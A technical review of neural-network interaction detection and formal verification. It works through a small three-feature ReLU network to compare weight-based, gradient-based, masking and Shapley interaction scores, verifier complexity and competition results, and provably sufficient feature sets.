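# Formally guaranteed feature-interaction explanations for neural networks and their use in hypothesis generation

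## What a feature interaction is and what can be proved about a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training sets these weights so that the outputs match a collection of examples. Trained networks are used for tasks such as medical diagnosis and fraud detection, but people can learn almost nothing from the weights about why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, most of which score the importance of each input variable, or feature. These scores leave out interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A feature-interaction explanation describes these interactions. It is formally guaranteed if a mathematical proof supports it, whereas most methods rely on sampling or approximation.

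Scientists were interested in joint effects long before neural networks. Genes work together in co-regulated pathways, and their interactions with drugs and the environment help to explain diseases and the effects of treatment (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*). Physicists may want to know which factors jointly give evidence of a new elementary particle, and doctors may want to compare the interactions inside a risk model with those in the medical literature (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017, *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*). The statistical tools date from the 1920s, when Ronald Fisher introduced two-way analysis of variance, which tests one pair of variables at a time. The number of tests grows exponentially with the size of the groups, so statisticians rarely go beyond groups of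 three. With a neural network, they can instead fit one model to all the variables at once and then find out which variables it combines.

### Defining an interaction

A feature is one input variable of the network, such as a patient's age or one pixel. The score is the number F(x) that the network computes for an input x. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the predicted class. With more than two, the network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the largest score.

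Two features interact in F if nobody can write F as a sum of two functions, one leaving out the first feature and the other leaving out the second. For a larger group I of features, the sum has one term per member, and each term leaves out its member:

F(x) = Σ f_i(x without x_i), with i running over I.

The group interacts exactly when no such sum exists. Tsang et al. and Chen et al. both use this definition and call the result a non-additive interaction. The product x1·x2 is the standard example, since no sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2 equals it. But log(x1·x2) contains no interaction for positive features, because it equals log x1 + log x2.

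A more hands-on version of the definition appears in *Function Trees* (2024): two variables interact if the change in F from moving one of them depends on the value of the other. The mixed difference turns this into a number. Move the first feature from a to a′ and the second from b to b′, and hold all other features at values r:

D = F(a′, b′, r) − F(a′, b, r) − F(a, b′, r) + F(a, b, r).

This is the change from moving both features, minus the changes from moving each alone. *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* (2009) describes the same quantity, for any number of variables, as their marginal interaction at a point for given increases. For the product, D equals (a′ − a)·(b′ − b), which is nonzero whenever both features move. For the logarithm, D is always zero.

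The two definitions are equivalent. If F is a sum of a function without the first feature and a function without the second, all the terms in D cancel. Conversely, suppose D is zero for all moves. Then F(x1, x2, r) = F(x1, b, r) + F(a, x2, r) − F(a, b, r) for any fixed a and b. The first term does not involve x2 and the other two do not involve x1, so F splits as required. One nonzero mixed difference therefore proves that an interaction exists, but finding zeros at a thousand test points does not prove that there is none, because D would have to be zero for all moves.

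Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output, so anyone who reports an interaction has to say on which scale it holds. Suppose the score is x1 + x2, with no interaction, and the logistic function turns it into a probability. Moving both features from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while moving either one alone raises it to 0.73. The mixed difference is about −0.08, so the features interact in the probability although they do not interact in the score. *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) allows for this by letting the analyst pass the prediction through a link function before decomposing it.

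### A small network

A network small enough to check by hand comes from a University of Lugano tutorial by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*. It has three features, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden units. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

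F = h1 − 4·h2

The network assigns class 1 if F ≥ 0 and class 2 otherwise. (Equivalently, the tutorial has two outputs, F and −F, and picks the larger.) At the sample point (1, 1, 3), h1 is 5, h2 is 0 and F is 5, so the class is 1.

Now move x1 and x3 from 0 to 4, once with x2 at 4 and once with x2 at 0.

| Score F | x2 = 4 | x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 4, x3 = 4 | 12 | 12 |
| x1 = 4, x3 = 0 | 8 | 8 |
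| x1 = 0, x3 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x1 = 0, x3 = 0 | −16 | 0 |
| Mixed difference | −16 | 0 |

With x2 at 4, moving x1 alone raises the score by 24 and moving x3 alone raises it by 20, but moving both raises it by only 28. Moving either feature is enough to switch off h2, so moving the other as well brings no further gain from h2. With x2 at 0, h2 stays off and the score is 2x1 + x3. For values of x2 between 0 and 4, the mixed difference for these moves is −4·x2. The interaction of x1 and x3 therefore depends on x2, which means the three features also interact as a group. A test at x2 = 0 alone would have missed the interaction of x1 and x3.

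Tsang and colleagues prove that features can interact only if their paths through the network meet at a common hidden unit, because contributions that meet only in the final weighted sum are simply added. A shared unit usually creates an interaction, but not always. In the example, x1 and x3 share both h1 and h2, but h1 contributes nothing to their interaction. Its input, 2x1 + x3, is never negative on this domain, so the ReLU passes it through unchanged. Establishing this requires knowing which values can reach the unit as well as the weights.

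### Proving a statement for every input

Neural network verification deals with statements of that kind. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) ask whether, given a network F, a set of inputs and a property P, P holds for every input z in the set. A verifier is a program that either proves that P holds or finds a counterexample. The property might be that small changes to an image do not change its class, or that a loan decision stays the same whatever the applicant's gender. For the small network, a verifier can check whether x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 guarantee class 1 for every x2 from 0 to 4.

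Testing cannot answer such a question, since x2 takes infinitely many values. For ReLU networks the question always has an answer that an algorithm can find, but in the worst case finding it is very hard. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, shows why by building logic puzzles out of ReLUs. The puzzle is 3-SAT: given a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", is there a way to set the variables to true or false that satisfies every clause? This problem is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Let r1, r2 and r3 be 0 or 1. The expression

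1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3)

is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise, which is how "or" behaves. A negated variable enters as 1 − r. Adding up k such expressions gives k exactly when all k clauses hold. Network inputs can also be fractions, so the construction adds for each input the output ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1, and requires it to be zero. Any program that can decide whether this network ever reaches the value k under those conditions has solved the puzzle.

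Deciding whether some input reaches a given output is therefore NP-hard, and proving that no input does is coNP-hard. The hardness comes from the ReLUs. Without them the network is linear, and Bollig notes that the question reduces to linear programming, which takes polynomial time. The problem remains hard even for some restricted architectures. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for networks with one input feature and layers four units wide, where the task is to check that the output stays at or above ½ for every input between 0 and 1.

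These are worst cases, and verifiers often do much better. One family of methods uses a general-purpose solver. The verifier encodes each ReLU, with input z and output y, as two possible cases, either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. It adds the region and the negation of the property as constraints, and the solver looks for values that satisfy them all. Any such values are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exist, the property is proved. For example, to prove that F ≥ 0 in the small network when x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, the solver looks for an input with F < 0. The first unit receives 5, so h1 = 5. The second receives x2 − 4, which is positive only if x2 exceeds 4, and the domain rules that out. So h2 = 0 and F = 5, which contradicts F < 0. If n ReLUs could each be in either case, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, which is why the worst case takes exponential time.

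The other family propagates bounds. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the layers, and the true value is certain to lie between them. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the lower limit of a weighted sum takes the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight; the upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU replaces negative limits by zero. With x1 = 1, x3 = 3 and x2 anywhere in [0, 4]:

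- 2x1 + x3 lies in [5, 5], so h1 lies in [5, 5].
- −x1 + x2 − x3 lies in [−1 + 0 − 3, −1 + 4 − 3] = [−4, 0], so h2 lies in [0, 0].
- F = h1 − 4·h2 lies in [5, 5].

Three lines of arithmetic prove that F = 5 for every x2, so the class is 1. If x1 is free as well, the same calculation shows only that F lies between −1 and 11. A lower limit below zero does not prove that the class can change, because the limits may be wider than the range of values F actually takes. Here, however, F = −1 at the point (0, 4, 3), so x3 = 3 alone does not fix the class.

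Interval bounds are too loose when the same feature raises the score through one unit and lowers it through another. If the score is changed to h1 + 4·h2, with x2 held at 4, x3 held at 0 and x1 allowed to vary, then h1 = 2x1 lies in [0, 8] and h2 = 4 − x1 lies in [0, 4], so interval arithmetic puts the score in [0, 24]. The true score is 16 − 2x1, which stays in [8, 16]. The interval is too wide because the method bounds each unit separately, as if x1 could take different values in the two units. Linear bound propagation removes much of this error by bounding units with linear functions of the inputs instead of constants. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that it is exact where the layers are linear, as they are in this example. Another way to tighten the bounds is to split the region and bound each part separately. Splitting the range of x1 at 2 narrows the interval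 result from [0, 24] to [4, 20], and more splits narrow it further. Verifiers that alternate between bounding and splitting in this way use a method called branch and bound.

### How far verifiers get

Since 2020 an annual competition has compared verifiers on the same problems, with a time limit for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools now combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

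That success rate somewhat overstates what verifiers can do. A deliberately minimal tool, entered as a baseline, solved 1,551 of the same problems, so simple techniques are enough for nearly half of them. One group of problems, designed to test verifiers on image-classifying transformers, uses two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Its proposers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. In a separate run on six mid-sized image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks within 1,000 seconds each, and on the worst network it failed on 14%. Those checks concerned tiny changes to an image. Proofs about explanations often let some features vary over their whole range, which is a larger region and usually harder to verify.

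A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, which an AI coding assistant wrote for its developers over two months, gave none. This count probably misses some errors, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance and catch a false "proved" only when another tool produces a counterexample. They name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

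Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results because it computes with floating-point numbers of limited precision. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques for networks cannot certify the software that actually runs, and provides 912 test problems for tools that aim to do so. Rounding might decide the class when a score is as small as 0.00001, though it hardly matters for a score of 5.

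### Behaviour, scores and data

The word "guarantee" turns up in this literature with three meanings, and a guarantee in one sense gives no assurance in the others.

The result F = 5 is guaranteed for every input in the region where x1 = 1, x3 = 3 and x2 is between 0 and 4, including inputs nobody has observed. Logic-based explanation works with such guarantees. Kolárik and colleagues trace it to abductive reasoning in program verification, where one looks for a condition from which an observed fact must follow. Here the condition is "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3" and the fact is "class 1". The set {x1, x3} is called sufficient because holding these features at their observed values fixes the class. The guarantee depends on the region, because if x2 could go up to 6, h2 would reach 2, the score would fall to −3 and the class would change.

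A guarantee can also cover the accuracy of a computed score. Suppose an analyst summarises the interaction of x1 and x3 by averaging the mixed difference −4·x2 over all x2 from 0 to 4. The exact answer is −8. A method that samples a few values of x2 might return −6 or −11 without indicating the size of the error. A method with proven bounds returns an interval guaranteed to contain −8. Bounding the mixed difference separately on each quarter of the range gives [−10, −6], and finer divisions narrow the interval further. Boetius and colleagues do something similar for the Shapley value, a widely used measure of a feature's average contribution to the output. But even an exact average does not show how strong the interaction is at a particular x2 (at x2 = 0 there is none) or which changes would alter the class.

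Both of these are facts about a fixed function and hold whether or not the network learned anything true, but a guarantee about the data depends on what the network learned. Tsang and colleagues define a statistical interaction by applying the non-additivity test to the expected outcome given the features. That function is unknown, and the network's score is at best an estimate of it. Chen and colleagues therefore aim for a statistical guarantee by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all reported interactions. In their simulations they set the target at 0.2, so on average no more than one in five reported interactions should be false. The guarantee rests on assumptions about how the features vary together, and it applies to the list as a whole, so it does not identify which interactions are false.

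A proof about the network requires no knowledge of the data. In the small network, the mixed difference of −16 comes entirely from the corner where x2 is 4 and both x1 and x3 are 0. If no training example were near that corner, the interaction would still be a proven property of the network, but it would be no evidence that the features interact in nature.

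## Interaction scores without guarantees: weights, gradients and sampled Shapley values

Most software for finding interactions in a network scores each pair or group of features and ranks them by score, without proving anything about them. The user decides where to cut off the list. These scores are quick to compute, even for networks far too large for verifiers, and in simulations they often rank the true interactions near the top. The small network from the previous section, F = h1 − 4·h2 with h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3) and h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3), illustrates what each score measures. All its interactions come from h2, which is positive when x2 exceeds x1 + x3.

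### Reading the weights

Neural Interaction Detection (2017) needs only the weights of the trained network. If features can interact only at a shared hidden unit, Tsang and colleagues reasoned, then the weights into and out of that unit should indicate how strongly they interact. For a group I of features and a unit i in the first hidden layer, the score is

ω_i(I) = z_i · min |W_ij|, with j running over I.

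Here W_ij is the weight from feature j to unit i. The factor z_i measures the unit's influence on the output and is the product of the absolute values of all the later weight matrices. Tsang and colleagues prove that the output changes by at most z_i times the change in the unit. The score of a pair is the sum over all units. They compared six kinds of average and chose the minimum because it found the most true interactions before the first false one.

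In the small network, z is 1 for h1 and 4 for h2. The pair x1 and x3 scores 1·min(2, 1) + 4·min(1, 1) = 5, and the other two pairs score 4 each. All three pairs interact, but the extra point for x1 and x3 comes from h1, which contributes no interaction on this domain. Replacing h1 with the sum of two separate units, ReLU(2x1) and ReLU(x3), leaves F unchanged at every input between 0 and 4 but lowers the score of x1 and x3 to 4. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) object more generally in *Explaining Explanations* that the score depends on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. The method also works only for plain feedforward networks, without convolutions or attention.

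The method is fast, however, and does not have to test every group of features. At each hidden unit it takes the features with the two largest weights, then the three largest, and so on, which gives at most p − 1 candidates per unit for p features. On ten synthetic functions with known interactions, a true pair outscored a false one 92% of the time on average. The figure was 87% for Additive Groves, an older method that fits regression trees with and without each interaction, and 70% to 76% for three other statistical methods.

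Some of the errors arose because a network can model the individual effect of a feature with units that also take in other features, and the weights then produce false interactions. Tsang and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each feature its own small side network. This raised the success rate from 85% to over 99% on one function, but lowered it from 98% to 70% on another because the side networks absorbed most of a real three-way interaction.

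### Second derivatives

Gradient-based scores start from the mixed difference. Dividing it by the sizes of the two moves and letting both shrink towards zero gives the mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂x1∂x3. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives at a point. A large entry for two features means that the slope in one changes quickly as the other moves.

This fails for a ReLU network. At (1, 1, 3), h1 is on and h2 is off, so F equals 2x1 + x3 at all nearby points. The gradient is (2, 0, 1) and every second derivative is zero. A score computed from the Hessian at this input is therefore zero for every pair, although moving x1 and x3 from 0 to 4 with x2 at 4 gives a mixed difference of −16. The same problem occurs at almost every other input, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and has curvature only on the boundaries between pieces. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural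 Networks* (2020) treats the second derivative of a ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with area 1. In the small network with x2 at 4, the spike lies along the line x1 + x3 = 4 and has strength −4. Integrating it over the square gives −4 · 4 = −16, which equals the mixed difference. But a program that evaluates derivatives at chosen points will almost never choose a point on that line.

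Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues published in 2021, deals with this by smoothing the network and then accumulating second derivatives along a path. It extends Integrated Gradients, a method for single features that starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to represent missing information, such as a black image. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from x′ to x and adds up the slope in feature i:

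φ_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, with t from 0 to 1.

Since φ_i is itself a function of the input, the same method can explain how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features this gives

Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫∫ s·t · ∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + s·t·(x − x′)) ds dt, where s and t each run from 0 to 1.

Integrating along a path matters even for smooth networks. Janizek and colleagues trained a smooth network on "exclusive or", where the output is high if exactly one of two features is on. The output is flat around all four possible inputs, so the Hessian there is zero. With the baseline at "both off", Integrated Gradients also gives each feature a score of zero when both are on, because their effects cancel, but Integrated Hessians gives the pair an interaction score of −5.48.

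To smooth the network, the method replaces each ReLU, after training, by the function SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(u) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βu)).

The larger β is, the closer this comes to a ReLU. It has second derivatives everywhere, so the spike becomes a ridge of finite width, and the interaction now shows up at points near the boundary. With β = 1, the mixed second derivative for x1 and x3 at (1, 1, 3) is −0.17. With β = 10, it is about −4 × 10⁻¹², which is effectively zero. The value at a single point therefore depends heavily on the choice of β.

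Smoothing also changes the function. With β = 1, F at (1, 1, 3) falls from 5 to 4.81. At the origin it falls from 0 to −2.08, which changes the class from 1 to 2. Smoothing also adds interactions. With x2 at 0, x1 and x3 do not interact in the original network, but in the smoothed one their mixed second derivative at the origin is −0.5. A large β keeps these distortions small but makes the integral harder to compute. Janizek and colleagues bound the number of points needed along the path for a network with a single hidden unit, and the bound grows with β².

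*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) applies Hessians to image classifiers. SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns, so the method uses a different smooth approximation. It starts from an influential pixel, collects the pixels whose Hessian entry with it exceeds a threshold μ, and repeats this from the strongest partner until the set reaches a maximum size. An image segmentation model keeps the sets within coherent regions, and a gradient-based score measures the importance of each set. On four families of image classifiers, the resulting maps were sparser and more faithful to the model than those of earlier interaction methods. However, the analyst must choose both μ and the maximum size, and strong pairwise interactions do not guarantee that the whole group interacts. In x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x1·x3, every pair interacts, but the three features together do not, because each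 term leaves one of them out.

### Comparing masked inputs

Derivatives are unnecessary if a method computes mixed differences directly. Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, introduced in 2020, runs the network on masked inputs, where baseline values replace some of the observed ones. For features i and j, let D(r) be the mixed difference between baseline and observed values while all other features are held at r. The detection score is

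½ · [D(x)² + D(x′)²],

so the method looks at only two contexts, one with all other features at their observed values and one with all of them at the baseline. (The general formula also divides D by the sizes of the moves, which the experiments on text and images set to 1.) For the small network at (1, 1, 3) with the baseline at the origin, D for x1 and x3 is −4 when x2 is 1 and 0 when x2 is 0. The score is ½ · (16 + 0) = 8.

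This simple score comes closer to a proof than the more elaborate ones. Because it consists of mixed differences, a positive value proves an interaction, apart from rounding errors, but a value of zero leaves the question open. Using only two contexts relies on the assumption that no higher-order interaction needs a mixture of observed and baseline values. That is plausible for a sentence with blanked-out words, but less so for a table of medical measurements, where a "baseline" blood pressure is just another blood pressure.

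The number of network runs Archipelago needs grows with the square of the number of features, which made it practical for the language model BERT and for ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. On four synthetic functions of 40 features, it ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting one. Neural Interaction Detection and a sampled Shapley interaction index did little better than chance on three of them. But Tsang and colleagues had designed the functions around the two contexts that Archipelago examines, so its perfect result mainly confirms that the method works as intended.

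Researchers also disagreed about what an interaction score should express. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", Integrated Hessians gives the pairs of negative adjectives positive scores. The Archipelago paper calls this unintuitive and scores a detected group by its total effect, which is the output with only that group present minus the output at the baseline. Janizek and colleagues answer that the positive scores reflect saturation, since each further negative adjective makes less difference once the review is clearly negative. They add that a total effect is a different quantity because it includes what each word contributes alone. They are right under the definition used here, because only the Integrated Hessians score measures non-additivity.

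### Shapley values and sampling

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. To apply it to a network, let v(T) be the score when only the features in the set T are present. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φ_i = Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / (n · C(n−1, |T|)),

where T runs over all sets without i, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of such sets of the same size. It is the average change from adding feature i, over all orders in which the features can be added. For pairs, the Shapley interaction index averages mixed differences in the same way:

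φ_ij = Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)] / ((n−1) · C(n−2, |T|)),

where T now runs over all sets that contain neither i nor j. For larger groups, the bracket becomes an alternating sum over all subsets of the group.

In the small network at (1, 1, 3), with absent features set to zero, the Shapley values are 8/3, −4/3 and 11/3. The interaction index for x1 and x3 is −2, the average of 0 and −4. x2 receives −4/3 because it lowers the score when the other two features are absent, even though it cannot change F when x1 = 1 and x3 = 3.

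An analyst can treat a feature as absent by inserting a fixed reference value, averaging over values drawn from other records, or averaging only over values that are plausible given the features present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the second and third choices give the same results only if the features are independent. A patient's age and years in work clearly are not, and drawing them independently would create patients aged 20 with 30 years of employment.

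With three features there are only two contexts per pair, but with 30 there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, so practitioners sample. Janizek and colleagues estimated that sampling all pairwise indices for 1,000 inputs with 500 features would take about 1,000 hours, even at 200 samples per index. Another approach reuses every evaluated subset for all the indices. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bound on this approach's variance grows in proportion to the number of features, n, for pairs and to n² for triples. Going from 10 features to 100 therefore multiplies the bound by 10 for pairs and by 100 for triples, at the same number of samples. Random error can also produce a nonzero estimate for a pair that does not interact.

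Their own method, ProxySHAP, fits a set of decision trees to the sampled values of v, computes the trees' interaction indices exactly, and then estimates a correction for the difference between the trees and the network. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than the previous best estimators with both small and large sampling budgets. The correction has high variance, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Without it, the interaction indices are exact for the trees but may differ from those of the network. Neither version gives proven bounds like those Boetius and colleagues compute for Shapley values.

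*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses Fisher's analysis of variance, which avoids sampling subsets. It divides each feature's range into L bins and fits the network's outputs with a constant, one table per feature and one table per pair. It then shifts the pair tables so that every row and column sums to zero, which moves all individual effects into the single-feature tables. A pair's interaction strength is the root mean square of its table. On the eight corners of the small network's domain, where each feature is 0 or 4, the table for x1 and x3 contains −2 twice and +2 twice, so the strength is 2. Unlike a single score, the table also shows where in the two features' ranges the interaction occurs.

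Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five Shapley-based methods on three regression problems with five to eight features, and ORACLE generally ranked the strongest pairs more accurately. However, they measured accuracy against the same analysis-of-variance strengths that ORACLE estimates, which gave it an advantage over methods built to estimate something else. ORACLE's accuracy also depends on its grid. On aerofoil-noise data, its ranking score fell from 0.98 (out of 1) with five bins per feature to 0.85 with nine, when many cells held too little data. ORACLE was less competitive in experiments on the internal representations of image and text models, where single coordinates have no clear meaning.

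### What the axioms guarantee

Theorems show that Integrated Hessians and Shapley values satisfy certain axioms, but this does not make their scores proven explanations. The best-known axiom is completeness, which requires the scores of all features to add up to F(x) − F(x′). Integrated Hessians satisfies a version for pairs, in which all the Γ_ij, including each feature's term with itself, add up to that difference. In the small network, the three Shapley values add up to 5, as completeness requires. Completeness gives the scores a meaningful scale and provides a check on the numerical integral, which according to Janizek and colleagues usually needs fewer than 300 points. But many different sets of scores add up to the same total.

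The scores still depend on the choice of baseline. The table gives interaction scores for x1 and x3 at the same input, (1, 1, 3), using three baselines. For Integrated Hessians, it gives the limit as β grows and the smoothed network approaches the original.

| | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (0, 4, 0) | Baseline (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(x) − F(x′) | 5 | 21 | −7 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0 | −0.55 | 0 |
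| Archipelago | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Integrated Hessians satisfies completeness in all three columns but finds the interaction in only one, because only the path from (0, 4, 0) crosses, between its endpoints, the boundary where h2 switches off. From (4, 4, 4), all three methods miss the interaction. The calculations are correct, but the methods cover different parts of the domain, and no axiom in this family requires a method to cover all of it.

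*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that single-feature scores have a weakness of this kind. If a score satisfies completeness and linearity (in a network without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get alone), then for networks of moderate complexity, a user who relies on it to tell whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP satisfy both axioms. When there is only one feature, for example, completeness forces its score to equal F(x) − F(x′), but a function that is 3 higher at x than at the baseline x′ may be either rising or falling at x. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on many inputs chosen to answer it.

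### Unstable rankings and arbitrary cut-offs

Experiments confirm that these choices matter. Janizek and colleagues tested four ways of choosing the baseline on simulated data with known interactions. Averaging over many baselines detected the interactions better than using any single baseline, and drawing the baselines from the training data worked best. Different methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six single-feature methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

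Explanations can also change while the prediction stays the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made hard-to-see changes to photographs that caused the explanation of a dog picture to look like that of a cat. They did this for six single-feature methods, including Integrated Gradients, on 100 images each, without changing the predicted class. For the gradient of a SoftPlus network with parameter β, they prove that the explanation can change by at most a constant times β times the distance the input moves along the surface of equal output. A smaller β therefore makes explanations more stable, but the explanations then describe a function further from the original network. Chen and colleagues say the same instability is a problem for interaction rankings.

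They also object that existing rankings favour pairs of features that are each important alone. In theory, a score built from mixed differences should avoid this, because it is zero for any additive function. But a trained network only approximates an additive relationship, and it may well leave larger accidental interactions between the features it uses most. In 2017, Tsang and colleagues traced false pairs to the features' individual effects, which fits this explanation.

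A ranking also needs a cut-off, which the methods set only by rules of thumb. Tsang and colleagues add interactions to a simpler model until its accuracy stops improving. The Archipelago illustrations show the top three or five pairs, and H-Sets depends on the threshold μ. When Chen and colleagues fed uncorrected interaction scores into a procedure for controlling the false discovery rate, the rate exceeded its target. Their method, Diamond, therefore removes the individual effects before it chooses a cut-off.

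## Sets of features that provably fix a prediction

A sufficient set is a set of features whose observed values are proven to fix the predicted class. The scores in the previous section come with no such proof. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves a loan for an employed 30-year-old with an income of 5,000 and a good loan history. If loan history and employment status form a sufficient set, the network approves everyone who is employed and has a good loan history, whatever their age and income within the domain.

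Formally, let x be the observed input. A set S of features is sufficient over the whole domain if

class(z) = class(x) for every input z in the domain with z_i = x_i for all i in S.

Many papers also require z to lie within a distance ε of x, which usually means that each free feature can change by at most ε. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses this version for image classifiers because explanations that let the free pixels take any value may be too coarse to be useful.

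The small network computes F = ReLU(2x1 + x3) − 4·ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3). At the input (1, 1, 3), F is 5, so the class is 1. F never decreases as x1 or x3 increases, and never increases as x2 increases. We can therefore test a set of fixed features by giving the free features the values that make F smallest, which are 0 for x1 and x3 and 4 for x2, and checking the sign of F.

| Fixed features | Worst input | F | Sufficient? |
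|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | yes |
| x1 = 1, x3 = 3 | (1, 4, 3) | 5 | yes |
| x2 = 1, x3 = 3 | (0, 1, 3) | 3 | yes |
| x1 = 1 | (1, 4, 0) | −10 | no |
| x2 = 1 | (0, 1, 0) | −4 | no |
| x3 = 3 | (0, 4, 3) | −1 | no |

In the table, fixing a single feature is never sufficient, but fixing any two is. The table applies when each feature can move by ε = 3 or more, because the region then covers the whole domain. With ε = 2, fixing x2 alone or x3 alone is sufficient, but fixing x1 alone is not. With ε = 1, the lowest possible score is 2, so the class cannot change and the empty set is sufficient.

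The full set of features is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, and smallest if no sufficient set has fewer features. Papers often call these sets "minimal" and "minimum", respectively. At (1, 1, 3), all three pairs are both subset-minimal and smallest. At (4, 1, 3), x1 = 4 is sufficient by itself, because x2 can then never exceed x1 + x3. The pair x2 = 1 and x3 = 3 is also sufficient, and neither value is sufficient alone, so the pair is subset-minimal but not smallest.

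### Delete and verify

The standard algorithm finds a subset-minimal set with one verifier call per feature:

1. Start with S containing all the features.
2. Take the next feature in some chosen order, and ask the verifier whether S without it is still sufficient.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, remove the feature from S. If the verifier finds a counterexample, keep the feature.
4. Stop when every feature has had one turn.

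One pass is enough because a feature that cannot be dropped from S also cannot be dropped later, when S is smaller, since the same counterexample still applies.

Suppose the algorithm tries to drop features in the order x1, x2, x3 at the input (1, 1, 3). The verifier proves that {x2, x3} is sufficient, so the algorithm drops x1. It keeps x2 because {x3} alone is not sufficient: the prediction changes at (0, 4, 3). It keeps x3 because {x2} alone is not sufficient either, as the prediction changes at (0, 1, 0). The algorithm therefore returns {x2, x3}. Starting with x2 would have given {x1, x3}, and starting with x3 would have given {x1, x2}. In each case the algorithm drops the feature it tries first, so a feature's absence from the explanation does not show that the network ignores it.

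The failed checks are also useful. Wu and colleagues point out that, without extra computation, the algorithm produces one counterexample for each feature it keeps, which is a concrete input on which the class changes. If the verifier runs out of time on a query, the algorithm can keep the feature. The result is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal.

Testing features in a good order gives smaller sets. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which lets each feature vary alone by ε and uses bound propagation to find a lower limit on the predicted class's score. It then tries to free the features with the highest limits first. It also tests consecutive features in batches and splits a batch only if the test fails. Compared with the original VeriX, its explanations were 38% smaller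 on a traffic-sign benchmark and took 90% less time on a handwritten-digit benchmark.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) warn in *FAME* that testing all the features in parallel and freeing every one that passes is unsound, because two features may each be irrelevant alone but critical together. In the small network, each of the three features passes its own test, yet freeing any two of them can change the class. However, if changing a feature alone can flip the class, that feature belongs to every sufficient set, so an algorithm can safely add all such features at once.

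### Why the smallest set is so hard to find

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that, for ReLU networks with binary features, checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, which is the usual difficulty of verification. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. The question is whether fixing some set S of at most k features keeps the class the same for all values of the other features. Even a correct guess at S is hard to confirm, unlike a solution to an NP problem, because confirming it is a verification problem.

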